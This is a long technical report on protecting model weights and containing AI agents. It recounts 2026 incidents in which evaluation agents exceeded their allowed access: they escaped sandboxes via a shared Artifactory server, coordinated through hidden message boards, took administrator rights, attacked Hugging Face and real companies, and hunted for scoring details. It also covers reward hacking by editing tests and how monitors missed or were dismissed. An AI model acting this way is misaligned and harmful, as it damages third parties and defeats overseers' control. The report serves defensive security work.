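The agents in this incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The trouble began during training in May, when agents that couldn't get files they needed for their tasks started leaving notes for one another on Artifactory. By May 26, some had used it to reach the internet. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. Agents overloaded Artifactory on July 4, and OpenAI then discovered that they had obtained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7, but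 agents reached the internet again early the next day.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in attacking Hugging Face. They found that the agents were mainly trying to get information about how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were probably impossible.

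OpenAI lists the systems that the agents reached:

| System | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory server | Administrator rights, a message board and a route to the internet |
| An application that a customer ran on Modal | Full control of the customer's container |
| Hugging Face | Control of 41 production workers, administrator-level access to a cluster, and four private code repositories |
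| An unnamed storage service | One user's account, which they used to store files |
| An OpenAI research cluster | Administrator rights and 956 secrets from a cloud secrets service |

Modal confirmed that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was breached in this case. OpenAI does not say whether the agents tried to break out of the customer's container.

The agents got into Hugging Face partly through workers that process datasets anyone can upload. Those workers had production credentials in their environment, and the agents could use them to reach other systems.

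The agents needed several flaws to escape, but their main way out was a service that OpenAI had deliberately made available to the sandboxes. Stronger isolation of the code would not have closed that route. The service also connected the sandboxes to each other, so one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds more. Blocking direct connections between sandboxes gives little protection if they can all write to the same server.

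OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The company believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, staff had already dismissed one alert in June.

### Anthropic's test environments

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that six runs had led to unauthorized access at three organizations. The earliest incidents dated to April.

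These agents did not need to break out of a sandbox because machines in the test environment had internet access, although Claude had been told it had none. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environment, and the access resulted from a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic could contact at first had not noticed the intrusions either.

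In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, an internal research model broke into a company's internet-facing application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The third incident shows why credentials should stay out of a sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company and routinely installed new packages to check them for malware, so it was effectively a tool machine. Claude obtained credentials that the package could reach on that system and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

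Anthropic at first considered these events closer to a failure of the test setup than of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that testing before release had not revealed "misalignment of this severity". The cause in the model matters less for the network design, because an agent may use an open connection on its machine whether or not it knows the connection is real.

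Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. That incident is evidence about the model's behaviour but provides little evidence about whether a sandbox can contain the model.

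### How close the agents came to model weights

None of these companies reports that an agent copied or reached model weights. OpenAI mentions weights only in describing its response. By July 23, it had locked down the weights of the research model's family. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. OpenAI also promises to control access to weights more tightly in general.

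OpenAI may have taken these steps to prevent anyone from running a dangerous model again, or because it feared a leak. The first explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI describes quarantining one family of models rather than replacing the keys for all of them.

OpenAI does not say whether the compromised cluster had a network route to any machine holding weights. It describes the cluster as supporting its virtual machine environments, which suggests that the cluster ran sandboxes rather than models. The 956 secrets are more worrying because they included keys for Artifactory and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and OpenAI does not say whether any of them gave access to weight storage. Its assurance that the incident did not affect customer data or products does not cover weights.

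The independent investigation cannot answer this either. Its agreed scope excluded the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the extent of the security compromise.

Anthropic states more directly that its tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its "sensitive internal systems". Those systems probably include the machines that hold the model weights, but Anthropic does not name them or explain how it verified the lack of access. It had also believed that the test machines had no internet access.

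The agents were looking for ways to pass their tests, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that they looked for weights. The fact that they took none is therefore weak evidence that the weights were well protected. OpenAI's agents had internet access for about eleven and a half days before an alert exposed them. At a steady 100 megabits per second, an intruder could have sent out about 12 terabytes in that time, enough for several very large models.

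An operator can test this boundary without risking a real model, for example by putting a decoy file on the weight hosts' network, telling agents in a sandbox to retrieve it, and setting an alarm for any attempt to open it. OpenAI plans to have its own models continuously test its network isolation and to add decoys that trigger alerts. Published results from such a test would be better evidence of how well OpenAI's weights are protected than the July incident is.

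## Where retrieved documents and conversation history are kept

An agent also needs information, such as documents relevant to its task and a record of what it has done so far. Where an operator can keep this information depends on its form. The operator can keep text on any machine, because the harness can copy it into the next prompt. Model data, meaning numbers that one particular model has learned or computed, is of little use without that model and has to stay on the weight host or in storage that the weight host can read quickly.

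A lease agreement might be a 100-kilobyte text file in a law firm's document system. After a large model processes it, the weight host may also hold about 8 gigabytes of intermediate values computed from the same text.

### Ordinary retrieval

Most retrieval services supply text, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a lawyer asks the firm's agent which leases let a tenant leave early. The firm has prepared by splitting its documents into passages of a few hundred words and running each through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, or vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors with the text and a list of who may read it. The question then goes through four steps:

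1. The embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*.
2. The retrieval service looks for passages whose vectors *d* point in nearly the same direction, usually by computing *q* · *d* / (|*q*||*d*|). With a million passages and 1,024 numbers per vector, a full comparison takes about a billion multiplications, so large indexes use shortcuts that examine only a fraction of the passages.
3. A reranking model reads the question together with each of the best hundred or so passages and scores every pair. This is slower than comparing vectors but usually more accurate.
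4. The harness puts the text of the top few passages into the prompt and sends it to the gateway.

Five passages of 400 tokens each add 2,000 tokens to the prompt, or 8 kilobytes. The weight host receives nothing else from the retrieval service and never contacts it. The harness handles the search like any other tool call. For example, SMG can present any MCP server as a built-in file search, according to PyTorch. The service should check the lawyer's permissions before returning any passages, since the model can repeat whatever is in its prompt.

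Steps 1 and 3 use the weights of other models, which are usually much smaller and often public. SGLang's gateway has separate addresses for embedding and reranking requests. The vectors in the index are also model data. If the firm changes its embedding model, it has to recompute them all, but it can replace the main model without changing the index.

An operator would weaken this separation by running the embedding model on the weight host. Doing so would use spare GPU capacity, but it would also connect that machine to the program that processes every newly uploaded file. RAND's SL3 rule on shared machines is a reason not to do this. Some operators may also want the main model to produce the embeddings, but the weight host would then have to return internal vectors, which a tokens-only filter would block.

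The selected passages are normally sent to the model in readable form, so whoever runs the model can see them even if the documents are stored elsewhere. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed methods for keeping such data confidential, including computing on encrypted data and running the model in protected hardware. None of the designs kept data confidential all the way from the query to the answer. A firm that cannot let a provider see its leases therefore has to run the model itself.

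### Documents that the model has already processed

A weight host can save time by processing a document before anyone asks about it. When a model processes a prompt, its layers compute a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the model uses to refer back to that token when processing later ones. These vectors form the KV cache. If the host saves the cache for a long manual, it can answer questions about the manual without processing it again.

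OpenAI lets developers cache reference material in advance for GPT-5.6 and later models by sending it in a "prewarm" request, which generates no output. Storing the cache for at least 12 hours costs 2.5 times the normal input price, and on most of these models each later read costs a tenth of the normal price. At those rates, three questions about a prewarmed manual cost 2.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.8 times the price of reading it once, compared with 3 times without the cache.

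A cached text can normally be reused only at the start of a prompt. In nearly every layer, a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it, so changing an early word invalidates the cache for everything that follows. The law firm therefore can't cache each of its leases separately and freely combine three of them. *PatchKV* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding which later parts of the cache must be rebuilt after an edit in the middle of a prompt. Precomputed caches suit material that many requests share, but ordinary retrieval is simpler for documents that change from one question to the next.

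### Lookups during the computation

Some models consult stored data while they compute. In kNN-LM, which researchers at Stanford and Facebook published in 2019, the model first runs over a large collection of text. At each position, the system saves the model's hidden state, its internal vector for the text so far, along with the token that came next. During generation, the system finds saved states close to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into the model's prediction:

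*p* = *λ* · *p*(neighbours) + (1 − *λ*) · *p*(model)

Here *λ* sets how much the neighbours affect the prediction. A search service on another machine would have to receive a hidden state for every token. Hidden states and log-probabilities together can reveal part of the weights, so kNN-LM is a poor fit for a narrow gateway.

RETRO, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, is easier to separate because its database is text. A separate embedding model finds passages similar to each stretch of 64 tokens, and extra layers in the main model process those passages. The search needs only text, so it can run on a different machine, but a long answer then requires a network request every 64 tokens. Neither design seems to have been used in a major commercial service.

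In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced Engram, a newer kind of lookup that adds very large tables of learned vectors to a model. They argue that an ordinary model wastes several layers working out that a common group of tokens is, say, a person's name, when it could look the group up.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model that uses Engram, the lookup takes the last two, three and four tokens at each position. Eight hash functions turn each group into row numbers, which gives 24 rows of 256 numbers each. The model joins these into one vector *e* and computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of *e* to use. In the original design, the gate is

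*α* = *σ*(*h* · *k* / √*d*), with *k* = *W*₁*e*,

where *h* is the current hidden state, *d* is its length and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula uses *h* and *k* after scaling them to a standard size. The model then adds *αW*₂*e* to its hidden state, after a small further adjustment that DeepSeek's version omits. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are ordinary weights.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The gate's value is 0.035 at "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of the novel's name. The model correctly names Anthony Burgess when the tables are intact, but names Ellen Gilchrist when they are compressed to about one bit per number.

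These tables are weights because training sets their values, even though they may look like a database. When Chen and colleagues replaced the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with zeros, its score on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, fell by 36.8 points from 52.4. Its answers still read well but contained wrong facts. The tables hold 196 billion parameters and take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files.

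Operators have a strong reason to move the tables off the GPUs. On a machine with eight GPUs, Chen and colleagues found that the KV cache could be nine times as large when the tables were in the machine's main memory instead of GPU memory. Moving the tables slows the model only slightly. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the machine can fetch the rows while the GPU computes the layers before the lookup. Cheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% for a table of 100 billion parameters.

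*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes sharing the tables between machines by keeping them in a memory pool connected through CXL, a standard that lets processors use memory outside their own machine. This would save hardware, but the pool would hold weights and would need the same protection as a weight host, even though it has no GPU. The pool could also expose conversations, because someone who knew the hash functions and could see which rows a weight host requested could test guesses about what a user had written.

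DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a commercial model that replaced DeepSeek's previous flagship, according to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table of 51 billion parameters. People outside Alibaba already run that model. In one case, described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the table took up 47.7 of the model's 115 gibibytes and stayed in main memory. Such tables make up 46% of all parameters in LongCat-Flash-Lite, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026).

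A company could also try to store its own documents in a lookup table. *TF-Engram* (2026) describes a way to build such a table without training and keep it on a solid-state drive. But the stored vectors often have to match one model's internal representation, so the documents would become model data. The company would have to rebuild the table to use another model. It would also have to keep the table where the weight host can read it while running the model.

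| Design | What reaches the model | Where the stored data can live | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Text | Anywhere | Common |
| Precomputed KV cache | Keys and values | Weight host, or storage it can read quickly | OpenAI's prewarming |
| kNN-LM | Predictions based on similar hidden states | Near the weight host | None known |
| RETRO | Text, read by extra layers | Anywhere | None known |
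| Engram and similar tables | Learned vectors | Weight host, or memory with the same protection | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

### Conversation history in two sizes

The session log is text, so an operator can keep it in an ordinary database. By default, SGLang's gateway stores history in its own memory, so a restart erases it. With Redis, the gateway keeps entries for only 30 days unless the operator changes the setting. A model can use an earlier message only if the message is in its prompt, so an outside vendor still receives whatever history each request includes, even if the gateway stores the history. SGLang's documentation presents storage at the gateway as a way to use vendors' models without sending them the history, but that can be true only of the stored copy.

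The KV cache for the same conversation is far larger. For each token, it takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value.

A KV head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each key or value vector. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per entry, one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes as keys and values, compared with 0.4 megabytes as token numbers.

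A million conversations of that length would fit on a few disks if stored as token numbers, but their KV caches would take up 33 petabytes, so an operator can afford to keep only the most recent caches.

The agent tasks in *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) used between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens, which would take up 3 to 134 gigabytes of cache for GLM-4.7. Spreading a model over many GPUs can make the cache larger. In *EfficientAgent*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with four KV heads on eight GPUs. Each GPU needs at least one head, so each head was stored on two GPUs and the cache took up twice the necessary space.

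Some developers have made the cache much smaller. DeepSeek reports 890 bytes per token for the global KV cache of V4.1-Flash, which shares keys and values between layers and stores them at low precision. A global cache for 100,000 tokens therefore takes only 89 megabytes, although the model may keep other data as well. This is small enough to send to another machine quickly, but the cache still can't be used without the weights.

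A KV cache is as sensitive as the conversation it came from. In the first layer of a typical model, a token's value depends only on the token itself, so someone with the weights could recover the text by comparing each stored value with the values for every token in the vocabulary. Caches also reveal information about the weights, because an attacker who could read the caches for prompts of their choice would learn the first layer's value for any token, which is computed from those weights. The weight host should therefore never return caches through the gateway.

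### What happens to the cache while a tool runs

When the programmer's agent starts a test suite, the weight host has nothing to compute for that session, but the session's KV cache still takes up GPU memory. The host can keep the cache there, which gives the fastest restart but leaves less room for other agents. It can move the cache to cheaper memory, which takes time in both directions. Or it can delete the cache, which frees the memory at once but means the GPU has to process the whole history again when the tool finishes.

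The best choice depends on how long the tool takes, which isn't known in advance. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Idleness is Relative*, analyzed almost 12,000 recorded sessions of Claude Code and Codex. Depending on the dataset, 44% to 72% of the pauses between model calls lasted under two seconds, but the longer ones accounted for 99% of the waiting time. The longest 1% of pauses lasted about nine minutes or more. Past pauses also predict the next one poorly. In *Capture the lifecycle*, a tenth of the pairs of neighbouring waits differed by a factor of at least 34 in one workload and at least 204 in another.

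The choice is easier for a chat service because people usually take tens of seconds to reply, which is long enough to move every cache out and back. An agent may read a file in a fraction of a second and then need its whole context again. The median contexts in the sessions Xia and colleagues studied were 98,000 to 124,000 tokens, so moving the cache for one could take longer than the tool call.

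Deleting every cache would force the model to reprocess nearly all of its prompt tokens. Shao and colleagues recorded coding agents fixing real software bugs, averaging 56 model calls per task. The agents submitted 1.86 million prompt tokens per task, close to the 2.3 million in the 41-call example, and the model had already processed 98.1% of all prompt tokens in the previous call. Reusing the stored caches made such runs up to 11.1 times faster.

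Moving caches to main memory helps only if there is enough of it. While one agent waits for a tool, the other agents' caches fill the memory and push its cache out. Shao and colleagues estimate the space needed as

(*A* − 1) × *N* × *β*,

where *A* is the number of active agents, *N* their average context length in tokens and *β* the cache size per token on each GPU. With 16 agents, 33,000 tokens and 24 kibibytes, this comes to roughly 11.4 gibibytes per GPU.

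The measurements fit that estimate well. With no main memory set aside for caches, the test workload took 212 minutes. With 5 gibibytes per GPU, it took 209 minutes, because the system deleted 79% of the cached data before using it. With 20 gibibytes, it took 128 minutes, and the system recomputed 93% fewer tokens than with 5. Memory beyond 20 gibibytes made little difference to recomputation.

The hardware also matters. Moving caches slowed every test on NVIDIA's H800, whose ratio of computing power to main-memory link speed is about seven times that of the other two GPUs tested. Recomputing is comparatively fast on such a chip. Operators should therefore test their own machines before buying memory to hold caches.

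Xia and colleagues built a scheduler, MORI, that makes the choice from an agent's recent behaviour. It measures idleness, the share of the last five steps that an agent has spent waiting for tools:

idleness = tool time / (model time + tool time)

MORI keeps the caches of the least idle agents on the GPU, moves the next group's caches to main memory, and discards the rest. In replays of real sessions under heavy load, the servers produced on average 64% more output than with the best competing method, and the 90th-percentile wait for the first token was 72% lower. The benefit depends on memory being scarce. With 20 agents and a small model, MORI was at most 8% ahead.

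*CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the length of a pause from the tool's name and arguments. In recordings of Claude Code use by people in the researchers' own laboratory, tool results triggered 20 times as many requests as users did at the median, and the median session lasted 36 minutes. At best, the method made sessions finish about 3.5 times sooner.

### Keeping the cache decision away from the tools

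These methods differ in how much information about the tools the weight host needs. MORI needs only the timing of requests and a label identifying the agent each one belongs to. Tiwari and colleagues use details of the tool call, which the model has written. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) goes further and proposes that a tool report its progress while it runs, so that the server can bring the cache back in time.

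Progress reports would improve the timing, but they come from machines that an attacker may control, so the weight host should not accept them directly. The harness could instead reduce each report to an estimated number of seconds and send it through the gateway, which would check that the estimate is within a permitted range. A false estimate could still keep a useless cache in memory and slow down other users, but it could not carry commands or code. MORI does well without these reports, so an operator who cares most about protecting the weights can leave them out.

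Where the cache is kept also affects security. Keeping it in main memory on the same machine adds no new connection. *TripleKV* (2026) adds a solid-state drive as a third level below GPU and main memory. The drive provides more room but may retain users' data after the machine loses power. *PatchKV* also mentions remote storage, which requires sending the cache across a network.

Storing caches remotely makes it difficult to limit outgoing data. At 200 gigabits per second, a speed that Xia and colleagues mention for accessing other machines' memory, a 33-gigabyte cache takes 1.3 seconds to move and a one-terabyte model would take 40 seconds. If gigabytes normally leave after every long tool call, a monitoring program may not detect when some of them are weights. A remote cache store should be on the weight hosts' private network and have no connection to the tool machines or the internet.

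### Routing by session

A saved cache is useful only if the next request can reach it. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines and chooses a machine based partly on the prompt's first tokens and current load. By default, SGLang's gateway also weighs prompt matches against load. If an operator runs several copies of the gateway, cache hits may drop by 10% to 20% because the copies do not share their records of what each engine has cached. The gateway also offers sticky sessions, which send all of a session's requests to the same engine.

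This routing leaves user data on the machines with the weights. An engine with prefix caching keeps recent conversations in processed form, even though PyTorch calls the engine behind SMG stateless. On Azure, Microsoft's *prompt caching* gives a limit of one hour after the last use for ordinary caches and 24 hours for extended ones, which can move to "GPU-local storage" when memory is full. OpenAI also has a 24-hour maximum and encrypts caches held in such storage. Customers cannot clear them manually. If a user deletes a conversation from a product's database, its cache may therefore remain on a weight host for up to a day.

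Sending all 41 calls of a task to one weight host still gives the session no access to the weights, and the agent has no more rights on that host than if the calls were spread over 41 hosts. The gateway picks the host, and the engine there checks whether it has a cache for the same opening tokens. The harness receives neither a copy of the cache nor an address where it could read one, and the session label can't be used to log in to the host.

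Users who share a cache can still learn something about each other. A request that matches cached text is faster and cheaper, so an attacker can submit guesses and see which ones match. OpenAI calls this cache-hit probing. It does not share caches between organizations, and it lets developers assign each customer a separate key to prevent probing within an organization. For GPT-5.6 and later, a prompt must have at least 1,024 tokens to be cached, which makes blind guessing impractical. The attack is more plausible when the cached text is a standard contract and the attacker knows everything in it except a name and a price.

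An operator could remove most user data from the weight hosts by deleting each cache as soon as an answer is complete. In the 41-call task, the model would then have to process about 25 times as many tokens, which few commercial services could afford. Keeping caches only in memory, separating them by customer and deleting them after a few idle minutes would require much less reprocessing, although the model would still have to process an agent's history again if the agent waited longer than that for a test suite or a person's approval.

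## Training runs and research agents that need the weights

A customer's agent uses a finished model whose weights don't change between requests. Inside the company that develops the model, training programs repeatedly rewrite the weights, send them between machines and save copies, and some researchers have to look inside the model to do their work. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said isolation is also hard there because training needs many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments.

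### Where the weights travel in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and then making its successful behaviour more likely. For an agent that fixes software bugs, one round has five steps:

1. Inference servers load the current version of the model, which makes them weight hosts.
2. A sandbox starts with a copy of a repository, and the harness runs the agent loop until the attempt ends.
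3. A reward program scores the attempt, for instance by running the project's tests.
4. A trainer, usually on other GPUs, computes new weights from the attempts and their scores.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the inference servers, and the next round begins.

In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. Attempt *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, gets the value

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

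If two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two successes get a value of 1.73 and the six failures −0.58. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. To avoid changing the weights too much in one update, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the inference server generated it, so it needs log-probabilities as well as text.

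| Link | What it carries | Weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server to harness, through the gateway | Tokens or text | No |
| Harness to sandbox | Commands, files and results | No |
| Harness to reward program | The finished attempt | No |
| Gateway to trainer | Tokens, log-probabilities and rewards | No |
| Between the trainer's GPUs | Gradients and parts of the model | Yes |
| Trainer to inference servers | The new weights | Yes |
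| Trainer to storage | Saved copies of the model | Yes |

*SAIL* (2026) describes a training system for scientific agents in which the harnesses exchange text with the inference servers much as they would in a product. A gateway routes all requests from the harnesses to the servers and records the token-level data that training requires. The harnesses can therefore work without seeing log-probabilities, which could help an attacker reconstruct part of the model. Researchers can also connect a new harness without building its logic into the training software.

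### What one training system measured

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that divides this work among several groups of machines. Sandboxes run on CPU clusters, while inference and training each have their own GPUs. The designers wanted to use expensive hardware efficiently, and a training round may run thousands of sandboxes at once, none of which needs a GPU.

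One test used 32 GPUs to train a model with 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs. A round took 366 seconds on average, with 54% of that time spent generating text, 23% training and 15% starting the sandboxes. When sandboxes failed, the average rose to 513 seconds. In Alibaba's production runs, sandboxes failed in about one round in ten, so unreliable sandboxes may add more delay than the network between them and the GPUs.

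The full system shortened training rounds by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05 compared with three alternatives. The system also matches tasks to different types of GPU and lets training overlap with new attempts, so the speedup doesn't isolate the effect of moving the sandboxes. But it shows that a company can separate the sandboxes without slowing training down. Alibaba also used the system for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a much larger model for Qoder, its coding product.

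The link between the model and a sandbox carries far less data than the link between the training and inference clusters. One exchange with a sandbox carries a few kilobytes to a few megabytes, while the weights took up 15 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model and 61 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model. Sending the larger model from the training cluster to the inference cluster took 30 seconds over an ordinary network connection and 9 seconds over RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory.

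At 366 seconds a round, the trainer would send out a new copy of the model about 236 times a day. For a one-terabyte model, that would be about 236 terabytes a day to each group of inference servers. A limit on outgoing data that allowed this much traffic could not stop a theft, so the trainer and the inference servers must be inside the same protected area. The inference servers must also accept the weight-loading commands that a product's filter would block. Only the trainer should be able to send these commands, over the weight hosts' private network.

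*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a similar division for agents that operate mobile phones. Training and inference run at the same time on separate groups of GPUs, so the inference servers use slightly outdated weights for some attempts. Running both at once keeps the GPUs busy but does not reduce the number of machines that hold the model.

Reward programs can increase the number of machines that hold model weights. Some tasks need another language model to judge the attempt, and Gao and colleagues run that model on a shared service that supplies GPUs on demand. This works well for a public model. If the judge is one of the company's own unreleased models, the shared service needs the same protection as the trainer.

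### Text that changes the weights

An intruder in a customer's sandbox can influence what the model writes next, but its weights stay the same. In training, the sandbox's output helps determine the next version of the weights, so an attacker who could make failed tests appear to pass would teach the model the wrong behaviour without access to the weight files.

If an agent finds a way to edit the tests in its sandbox, it may earn a reward without fixing the bug, and the trainer will then make that trick more likely. The reward program should therefore run in a fresh sandbox with its own copy of the tests. The reward program still needs isolation because it runs code that the model wrote.

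Models in training also need stricter containment than finished ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that they may not yet have completed safety and alignment training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided for each type of work whether it could resume. A significant number of runs were still waiting in mid-August, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

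The monitoring OpenAI added uses about 20% as much computing power as the model inference it monitors. It begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. These classifiers must run on the machine that holds the weights or receive hidden states from it, so they add work to that machine. The later stages examine tool actions and written reasoning, which are text, so they could run elsewhere.

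### What OpenAI asks of containment

In October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would train without access to the live internet. The company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" of saved web pages where agents can still practise browsing and searching. OpenAI had its own agents attack the new setup. They escaped from virtual machines and found ways to exchange messages through shared hardware, but found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading the monitors.

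OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. But the Israeli news site ynet reports in *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* that OpenAI says it cannot disconnect the infrastructure completely, because running and supervising experiments requires outside connections. Presumably the models have no route out, while staff can still manage the cluster from elsewhere. Those management connections could expose the weights, since a person who can start jobs remotely can often fetch files as well.

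*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, considers a full physical disconnection impractical because research teams would have to be stationed at data centers around the world. OpenAI's offline world avoids this problem by cutting off only the models and leaving the staff connected.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that companies document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. The containment guideline, quoted in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, calls for using unfinished versions of the model to repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and the outer network barriers. The guideline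 also covers "all services that the model could touch during training", such as the internet cache.

A test of whether an agent can get from a sandbox to the weights would fit that guideline well, although the quoted text does not specifically mention one. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the agents that employees use for everyday research.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists some of the procedures. Several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This rule would not have been enough on September 20, when a training agent reached an outside chatbot. ynet reports that a staff member acknowledged the alert within about three minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours because of confusion about whether to stop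 it. An automatic pause that only a person can lift would be safer.

### How many agents work inside a laboratory

Developers also use finished or nearly finished models to do research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. The first figures, from September 2026, are self-reported, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

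Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The article also reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 to people.

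A person cannot approve every action at this scale, so the permissions agents start with matter more than they would with a few dozen agents. These figures don't show how many of the 30,000 agents could reach model weights.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Even in limited internal use, it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring of whole tasks.

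An agent that uses a researcher's account is a particular risk to the weights because it can do whatever the researcher can. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), more than one person had to approve access to storage containing weights, and that access expired after a set period. If a researcher gets this access for an afternoon, any agent running under the same account gets it too. Agents therefore need their own accounts, and a person's approval should never extend automatically to an agent.

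### Three kinds of research task

Most research tasks do not require a copy of the company's best model, even if an agent needs that model to do the thinking.

| Task | What the agent needs | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, analysing results | The model, through the gateway | Ordinary sandbox |
| Small experiments, kernel tests | GPUs and small or public models | Separate GPUs |
| Fine-tuning, interpretability, tests with internal access | The protected weights, directly or through a service | Among the weight hosts |

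An agent that writes code or draws graphs can work like a customer's coding agent, with no route to the weights. But some of its code will later run on the weight hosts, perhaps as part of the inference engine or the trainer. The company therefore has to review that code first, even if it isolated the agent well.

Small experiments need GPUs but not the protected weights. Researchers often train a small model from scratch to see whether an idea is worth trying on a large one. They also test kernels, the short programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. A kernel's speed depends mainly on the size of the matrices it multiplies, so an agent can test it with random numbers. An agent can also use random weights to test whether a huge model fits on a group of machines.

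Random weights are less useful for models that send each token to only a few parts of the network. Training determines which parts receive the most tokens, so a random version may spread tokens more evenly than the real model does. The company could record how many tokens each part receives in the real model and give the agent those counts.

The remaining tasks need access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability as work that requires it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. Interpretability researchers study the computation inside the model and may alter it to see how the answer changes. Most evaluations need only the gateway, but evaluators may have to read the model's hidden states to find out whether it internally recognizes that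 it is being tested.

The program that runs such an experiment needs the weights, but the agent that designed it may not. Suppose an agent wants to find out whether a model's hidden states reveal when it is being tested. It can train a probe, a simple formula that takes a hidden state *h* and estimates the probability that the text comes from a test:

*p* = *σ*(*v* · *h* + *b*)

Here *σ* keeps *p* between 0 and 1, and training fits the vector *v* and the number *b* to labelled examples. With 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and 8,192 values per hidden state, the hidden states from a single layer take up about 164 gigabytes at two bytes per value. The finished probe takes up 16 kilobytes. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take two and a half minutes to send the probe out of the protected machines and about 47 years to send the hidden states, so it makes sense to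 train the probe next to the model and send out only the probe.

### Separate GPUs

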